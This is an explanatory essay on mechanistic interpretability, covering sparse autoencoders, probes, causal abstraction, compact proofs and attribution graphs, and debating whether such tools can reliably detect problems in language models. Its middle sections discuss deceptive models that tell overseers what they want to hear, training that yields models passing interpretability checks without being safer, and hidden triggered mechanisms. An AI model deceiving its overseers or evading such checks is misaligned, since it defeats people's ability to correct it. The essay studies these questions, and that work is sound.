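# Using interpretability to explain and predict the behaviour of language models, and its limits

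## The tools for looking inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, are learned from data. A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Its developers choose the training procedure but not the computations that training produces, and nobody can read those computations from billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. Most of what people know about these models therefore comes from giving them inputs and observing their outputs.

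Mechanistic interpretability also examines the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. This definition is demanding because it excludes descriptions of a model's internals that have no practical use.

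### From tokens to a prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 in which every token's vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

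h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l. Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and adds in a weighted mixture of their information. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the model's neurons. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream because every component reads from it and writes to it.

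After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the residual stream holds 512 of them per token. Anyone who has the model on a computer can read them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But the activations have no labels to show what they represent.

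### Neurons and superposition

One way to supply labels is to note which texts make each neuron active. This sometimes works, but more often the texts have nothing in common. In the one-layer language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

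The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

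*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why rarity matters. Let two features each independently equal 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel out, which has probability p². It is nonlinear, and it recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear reading recovers half, however rare the features are. One number can therefore carry two concepts if they seldom occur together and the reading can be nonlinear.

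A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features represented by these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears weakly active.

It is less certain that full-sized language models work this way than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Mixed neurons, which respond to several features, do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls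 for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues add a geometrical example. If two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons now respond to both features, although the features still do not overlap. The weaker claim that a model's concepts need not line up with its neurons survives these objections, and it is enough to motivate the tools that follow.

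### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature, the proposed alternative to the neuron as a unit of analysis, is a pattern in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as text in French or references to court cases. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Most methods assume that a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed vector present to a varying degree in each activation. This assumption holds for many concepts but not all, and researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues preferred not to define features as properties that humans understand, because a network may well pick up on something that people have yet to discover.

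Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The input x is one activation vector. The matrix Wₑ holds one detector per feature, and multiplying x by it gives one number per feature. The bias bₑ shifts each number and so acts as a threshold. ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. The result, f, lists how strongly each feature is present. It is longer than x but mostly zeros. The second line uses f to compute x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The formula adds these columns together in the amounts given by f, then adds a constant baseline b_d.

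Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the entries of f, which penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength. Researchers set the number λ by hand to balance the two terms, and a higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Without the second term the problem would have no useful answer, because f is longer than x and infinitely many choices of f would rebuild the same activation. The network could still lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the columns of W_d to match, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) holds every feature direction at a fixed length.

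The penalty also lowers the measured strength of features that really are present. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer designs that avoid this by learning a threshold for each feature or by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Bricken and colleagues applied a close variant to the 512-neuron layer that contained the citations-and-Korean neuron. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature in that dictionary was interpretable.

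The loss does not measure what a feature means or how the model later uses the activation. A feature's effect on the output therefore played no part in finding it, so it can serve as an independent check. But for the same reason, a low loss is weak evidence that the model itself uses these features. People label the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each is most active and writing a description, which Lamsiyah and colleagues rightly treat as a hypothesis to be tested. Good scores on the usual tests are not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests. Researchers also do not agree that neurons had to be abandoned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that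 MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these learned features.

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that x̂ fails to reproduce. The model still computes with this part, although it is easy to treat as noise. An observer who reads only f cannot tell whether a concept is missing from the activation or only from the dictionary.

### Probes, interventions and steering

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which extracts features that nobody has specified, a probe tests for a property chosen in advance. To find out whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, for instance, a researcher collects the layer's activations for many words, labels each word as a noun or a verb, and trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the layer carries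 that information.

A successful probe shows only that the model carries the information, which it may never use. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. In the example of two features stored in one number, a linear probe never recovers more than half the variance, though other methods can read both features almost perfectly.

Researchers test whether the model uses a feature by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active on apostrophes. If the model relies on this feature to continue words such as "let's", removing it should make an "s" less likely to come next. When they removed it, the likelihood of "s" fell more than that of any other token in the vocabulary.

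If a researcher changes f to f′ and feeds the model the rebuilt activation, this also removes the reconstruction error, which may change the output on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation, x′ = x + W_d(f′ − f), which preserves the error. Even then, the edited activation may be one that no natural text would produce.

Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds or subtracts a direction to change the model's behaviour, whether or not there is an explanation to test. The standard example is a single direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that this direction *is* the model's representation of refusal, since there may be others that nobody has found.

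### Explaining, predicting and changing

Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about household chemicals. Someone may want to explain the refusal by finding the internal steps that produced it, to predict whether the model will also refuse a reworded version or the same question in Portuguese, or to stop it from refusing such questions. Writing about interpretability often conflates these aims, although achieving one does not guarantee the others.

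An edit that changes a model's behaviour need not explain it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from work by Makelov and others, in which researchers edited a direction in the activations and the model's answer changed as they had hoped. The edit worked by sending a signal through a route that was dormant in the unedited model, so it showed nothing about how the model ordinarily produces the behaviour. A correct explanation can also fail to give control. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing the one it really uses may change nothing, because the other takes over. Prediction is possible without either explanation or control, since a probe may forecast an output from a variable that merely accompanies the real cause. The probe then becomes unreliable on inputs where the variable and the cause no longer occur together.

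Shi and colleagues reserve the top of a six-level scale for claims to have understood a mechanism. To reach that level, an account must predict what happens under changes it was not fitted to. This is a much harder test than explaining an output the researcher has already seen, and it is the one that matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model on inputs nobody has tried.

### Two microscopes

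In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which compares the company's version of these tools to a microscope. The work, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, goes beyond listing features by linking them into attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced others on a single prompt. The post is inspired by neuroscience and argues that talking to a model, like talking to a person, reveals only so much about what goes on inside.

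It also describes the method's limits. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and making sense of the result takes a few hours of human effort. Some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools. This possibility is the weakest point in the comparison with a microscope. A partial image would still show the specimen, but the lens here is itself a trained network, and only an intervention on the original model can show whether a structure belongs to the model or to the lens.

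The phrase "microscope AI" is older than Anthropic's microscope metaphor and refers to using a model as an instrument for learning about the world, whereas Anthropic's microscope is for studying the model. Evan Hubinger (2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he stressed was his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and he later co-wrote the superposition paper at Anthropic. The proposal was to train a model to predict data, never let it act in the world, and use interpretability tools to extract what it had learned, so that people could act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example, as Hubinger reports it, was extracting the linguistic knowledge stored inside Google Translate instead of using its translations. On Hubinger's account, Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to compete with AI systems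 that act, and put more weight on using the same tools to catch problems in a model before release, while developers could still discard it and train another.

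## Why knowing the mechanism should help predict behaviour

A developer who is about to release a language model has seen how it behaves on some prompts and needs to know how it will behave on the rest. The argument that interpretability can help has four premises:

1. Behavioural tests reach only some of the inputs that the model will meet.
2. A mechanism that researchers find on tested inputs also operates on untested ones.
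3. The tool has found a mechanism of the model and not an artefact of the tool.
4. Whatever the description leaves out does not change the prediction.

If all four hold, an observer can work out from the mechanism what the model will do on a prompt that nobody has tried.

### What tests from outside miss

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are ten tokens long. Testing a sample of prompts gives a good estimate of how a model behaves on average, but it can easily miss rare failures. If the model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A million tests without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly three in a million. A service that answers a billion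 prompts could still fail on 3,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, but people trying to jailbreak a model (get round its safeguards) deliberately look for prompts unlike those tested.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that developers look for deceit by talking to their models, but cannot trust the answers if a model is deceptive. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but which nobody would rely on.

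Testing a model from outside can go beyond simply asking it questions, though. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists some ways in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Researchers can put the same questions to many copies of a model and look for inconsistencies, or build situations that tempt it to misbehave. They can also edit the reasoning it writes before answering to include the conclusion that this is not a test. Researchers learn more from each prompt with these methods, but they can still try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

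Most interpretability research also relies on a sample of inputs. Activations exist only while a model is running on some input, and an attribution graph describes a single prompt. A researcher who studies activations is therefore sampling from the same 10⁴⁷ possibilities as someone who tests the model's behaviour. Only the parameters stay the same for every input, so the researcher must either reason from them directly or trust that findings from the sample carry over to other prompts.

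### Mechanisms that stay off

We can reasonably expect a mechanism found on some prompts to operate on some others too. A model has far too few parameters to store a separate answer for every prompt, so it has to reuse the same computations on many of them. The computation can still differ between prompts, even though the parameters are fixed, because attention weights depend on the tokens and functions such as ReLU switch off different neurons for different inputs.

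Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s − 10), where s measures how closely the text matches some unusual phrase, and s never exceeds 8 in any test. The neuron always outputs zero in these tests, so deleting it changes nothing, no attribution graph includes it, and a description of the model without it fits every observation. Then a user types something for which s is 15. The neuron outputs 5, and if its outgoing weights are large, the model may behave quite differently from anything the researchers saw. Their intervention experiments would not have revealed this, since they used only prompts that left the neuron off.

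The dormant neuron is still in the parameters, so an interpretability researcher, unlike someone who sees only outputs, can list the parts of the network that an explanation never uses and look for what would activate them. This is feasible in a small network. In a large one, most features are inactive on any given text, so inactivity alone is no reason for suspicion.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that short explanations leave out rare cases. In their view, much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those situations are often where the risks are. They cite two explanations that failed or weakened when the input changed. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, shared a clear pattern,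 but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task to a group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components accounted for the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Both cases show that a description fitted to one kind of text can be incomplete for another. Neither involved a hidden mechanism that only a particular trigger activates. Two examples chosen by critics can't establish how often this happens, which would take controlled tests on new inputs. But they do show that each claim that a description carries over to another kind of text needs its own evidence.

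### Many circuits, one behaviour

Researchers usually accept a proposed mechanism because it passes some test, such as reproducing the model's outputs. How much passing proves depends on how many other mechanisms would also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such mechanisms in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Explaining how the network computes XOR means identifying which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

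Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions. Starting from the network, they tried every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to assign a logical step to every neuron in a circuit, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

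They started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To check a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one reading. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

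Some of this is less alarming than it sounds. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it, and many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap. A network may also have several ways of computing the same output, so that more than one circuit correctly describes something it can do. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, and it doesn't matter which of the 45,500 readings is right for predicting the output on those four.

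Knowing the mechanism matters when the tested inputs are only a sample, because explanations that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. Even where explanations agree about behaviour, they can disagree about the effects of interventions. For example, an observer who thinks a neuron is part of the circuit will expect deleting it to disrupt the behaviour, while one who thinks it is not will expect no disruption.

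Defenders of the programme can give up on uniqueness and require only that an explanation be useful for prediction or control, an option Méloux and colleagues discuss. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions. This reply suits anyone whose goal is prediction. However, fitting the behaviour already observed then counts for little, since thousands of rival explanations fit it too, so an explanation must also predict behaviour on inputs that its discoverers did not use.

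Another option is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so that a researcher who leaves out a part must show that its absence has no causal effect.

A defender can also object that language models are nothing like networks of a few neurons. The data partly support this, because training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, and a language model has to perform a vast number of tasks with the same parameters. However, the reduction levelled off after four gates, and the number of explanations grew steeply with network size. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't should have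 to show that.

### When the tool supplies the algorithm

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers looking for an algorithm in a network often first transform the activations with a trained function φ, called an alignment map. They apply φ to the activations h at one layer on one prompt and treat some of the numbers in φ(h) as a variable in the algorithm. They then replace those numbers with the ones from a second prompt, convert everything back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation. The swap succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy, and researchers treat a high value as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. They call the general approach causal abstraction.

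Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this evidence is worthless if there is no restriction on φ. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
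- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to host the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *every* algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly for some choice of φ. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so φ can work as a huge lookup table. For each combination of prompts a researcher might mix, the table holds an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires.

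Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout their training. The version with 410 million parameters begins to get such sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps. When φ was an eight-layer neural network, the match between the algorithm and the model was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, when the model's parameters were still random. The untrained model had not learned the task, so the algorithm must have come from φ.

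The obvious fix is to allow only linear maps, and the same experiment partly supports this. Linear maps matched the untrained model poorly and improved roughly in step with its actual performance. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. The restriction may also cause the method to miss variables that the model does not store linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear interpretation in this experiment but say they cannot formally justify it.

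The defender has a better reply, based on generalisation. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. In the main experiments the maps had done well on unseen examples, so new examples exposed the artefact only when they differed from the training data in a relevant way. Running the whole method on an untrained network is another easy check, because a method that succeeds there provides no evidence about the trained one.

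This makes the argument partly circular. Researchers look for a mechanism so that they can predict behaviour on new inputs, but the main evidence that the mechanism is real is that it predicts behaviour on new inputs. An explanation that has held up on several different kinds of new input still deserves more trust on the next kind, but finding a mechanism doesn't by itself justify extrapolating from it.

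### Proofs from partial understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a mathematical guarantee on how much harm the omitted parts can do. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

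The model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit increase in the number, and the model copies the numbers it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 51 and the others are much smaller, 51 gets about 77% of the attention and 50 about 23%, so the model outputs 51.

A proof in this setting is mostly a calculation. A program takes the model's parameters and returns a number, and a separate mathematical argument proves that the model's accuracy is at least that number. The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but each additional number in the input multiplies the computation by at least 64.

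Knowing the mechanism lets the program skip most of the inputs. For instance, Gross and colleagues derived simpler sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers, from four-number sequences, and showed that if one of these models is right on the simpler sequences, it must also be right on the originals. For any part of the model the explanation does not cover, the program assumes the worst values that part could take.

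| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model, and which of them matter | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder | The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy that the proofs guarantee changes. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of sixteen lowers the guarantee by another twenty-five points. The proofs in the last two rows need the same amount of computation, but one additional piece of knowledge doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared models under the same type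 of proof. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on the size of a number gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to true.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them. The idea is attractive because a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the guarantee false. Researchers therefore don't have to establish which of many rival explanations is true. They also don't have to assume that a mechanism carries over to untested inputs, because the proof covers every input in the specified set.

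However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on random inputs, and a model with a floor of 95.3% could still fail on almost 5% of them. A guarantee also requires a formal definition of success, which is available for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but we have no such definition of deceiving the user.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the finished product introduces only a small error, but a shorter proof would require simplifying each matrix separately and allowing for the errors to combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

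The gap gets so wide because independent errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case calculation has to assume they don't. If 10,000 independent errors, each of size ε and equally likely to be positive or negative, are added together, the worst total is 10,000ε and a typical one is about 100ε. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel in a neural network. They suggest that future work might argue about the typical case instead. That would probably give believable figures for much larger models, but it assumes that the errors don't tend to have the same sign. This assumption is least safe for inputs chosen because they make the model fail.

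A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. In a further reply, a commenter warned that a reconstructed activation could carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features. What today's tools omit has to be measured, but the proposal sets a high standard, because the understood part would have to work as a model on its own.

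### How much reliability to expect

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He compared the result to an MRI scan. He also gave Anthropic a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal, because "most" implies a count of all the problems a model has, including those nobody has found. Researchers have such a count only for problems they plant themselves. Much work probably remained, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

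He considers the work urgent because very powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools are ready. He does not treat success as all or nothing. He wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like an exam that students have not seen in advance. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train a model on what the tools show, and should not use them too often to adjust its training. Otherwise, training may produce a model that passes the tools' checks without being safer.

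Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Hiscott expect the programme to fail. Their main argument is that an advanced model is too complex to compress into an explanation a person can grasp. The model's parameters fill terabytes, and such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model in the first place. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. They add that a decade of promising interpretability methods has produced very little of practical use.

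The compression argument is a strong objection to seeking a complete and readable account of a whole model. It is a weaker objection to explaining one behaviour, because that explanation may be short even if the model is enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend a method that uses internal evidence, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model without tracing the steps in between. This removes the need to find the right circuit, but the question of carry-over still arises for these patterns, just as it does for probes.

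Nanda's post explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability tools have errors too, and proving that something is absent is especially hard. Although finding a mechanism for deception would be important, a researcher who finds none may have missed it.

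Nanda concludes that, without a major breakthrough, neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against systems much more intelligent than people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, later reported that Nanda now regards the most ambitious version of the programme as probably dead. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described his team's move towards work that they can check on current models.

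Nanda still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose an outside test misses 20% of dangerous models and an internal check also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both fail on only 4% of dangerous models, but if they always miss the same ones, the internal check adds nothing. On this view, an imperfect tool can be well worth having, depending on how often it catches dangerous models that the other tests miss.

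## Case studies of single prompts

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's microscope, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers checked many of their explanations by intervening on the original model, so these studies show what someone can predict from a proposed mechanism.

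### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen and colleagues first build a substitute for the model's MLPs out of features. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

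aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists how strongly each of that layer's features is present, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. The matrix Eₗ detects features, and each matrix D turns the features of one layer into a contribution to the MLP output of another. JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, with the real MLP output as the target. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

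Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to follow, but it may misdescribe the model. It doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another in the layer-by-layer version.

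The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so a network that used them in place of the MLPs would diverge from the original model. To correct this for a single prompt, the researchers record the original model's attention weights and the factors that rescale each vector on that prompt, and impose both on the substitute network. They also add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. The substitute then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This match is not evidence that the features describe the model correctly, because the error nodes guarantee it whatever the features are.

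With attention fixed, a feature's direct influence on a later feature is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant weight. The later feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of all the incoming influences. Error nodes send influence but receive none, because the method cannot break them down further.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links. An algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and removes the least influential. The default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

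People then name the remaining features and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about a made-up National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. Names can be wrong even in simple cases. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They first thought it represented answers ending in 5, because of what came next in the texts that activated it.

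Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. The case studies below predate that paper.

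### From a graph to a prediction

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 2.0 on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature contributes 1.1, which is its strength of 2.2 times its weight of 0.5. A "capital" feature contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes the remaining 0.3.

If a researcher removes "Texas", the graph predicts an input of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, "say Austin" would stay on at less than half its strength, and with a threshold of 1.0 it would switch off. Instead of removing a feature, the researchers often set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. If doing this to "Texas" lowered the input by 2.2, the result would be 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, which switches "say Austin" off at either threshold.

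The original model may respond differently. The calculation leaves the 0.6 and the 0.3 unchanged, but removing "Texas" could change the attention weights and therefore the contribution from "capital". Some of the error could be information about Texas that the dictionary missed. Features that were off, and so absent from the graph, could switch on.

These discrepancies build up as the change passes through the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over many layers the discrepancies grew considerably, especially in the size of the effect. The graphs still ranked influences fairly well. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect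 of removing the first feature from the original model. A graph is therefore better at identifying which features matter than at predicting how much the output will change.

The interventions are also weaker tests than they might seem. Lindsey and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers for each change and used the one with the largest effect. Their procedure also blocks indirect effects within that range, so some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which gave them one less opportunity to fit the explanation to the result.

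### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". It could reach that answer either by identifying the state and then recalling its capital, or by repeating something it memorised. Earlier research had found evidence of two-step recall in language models, so the two-step account was already plausible before anyone drew the graph. The graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

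When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In their best test, the researchers took the features for California from the graph of a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This answer is expected if the model recalls the state and then its capital, but not if it has only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers also tried places that are not US states, some of which needed a stronger injection before the answer changed.

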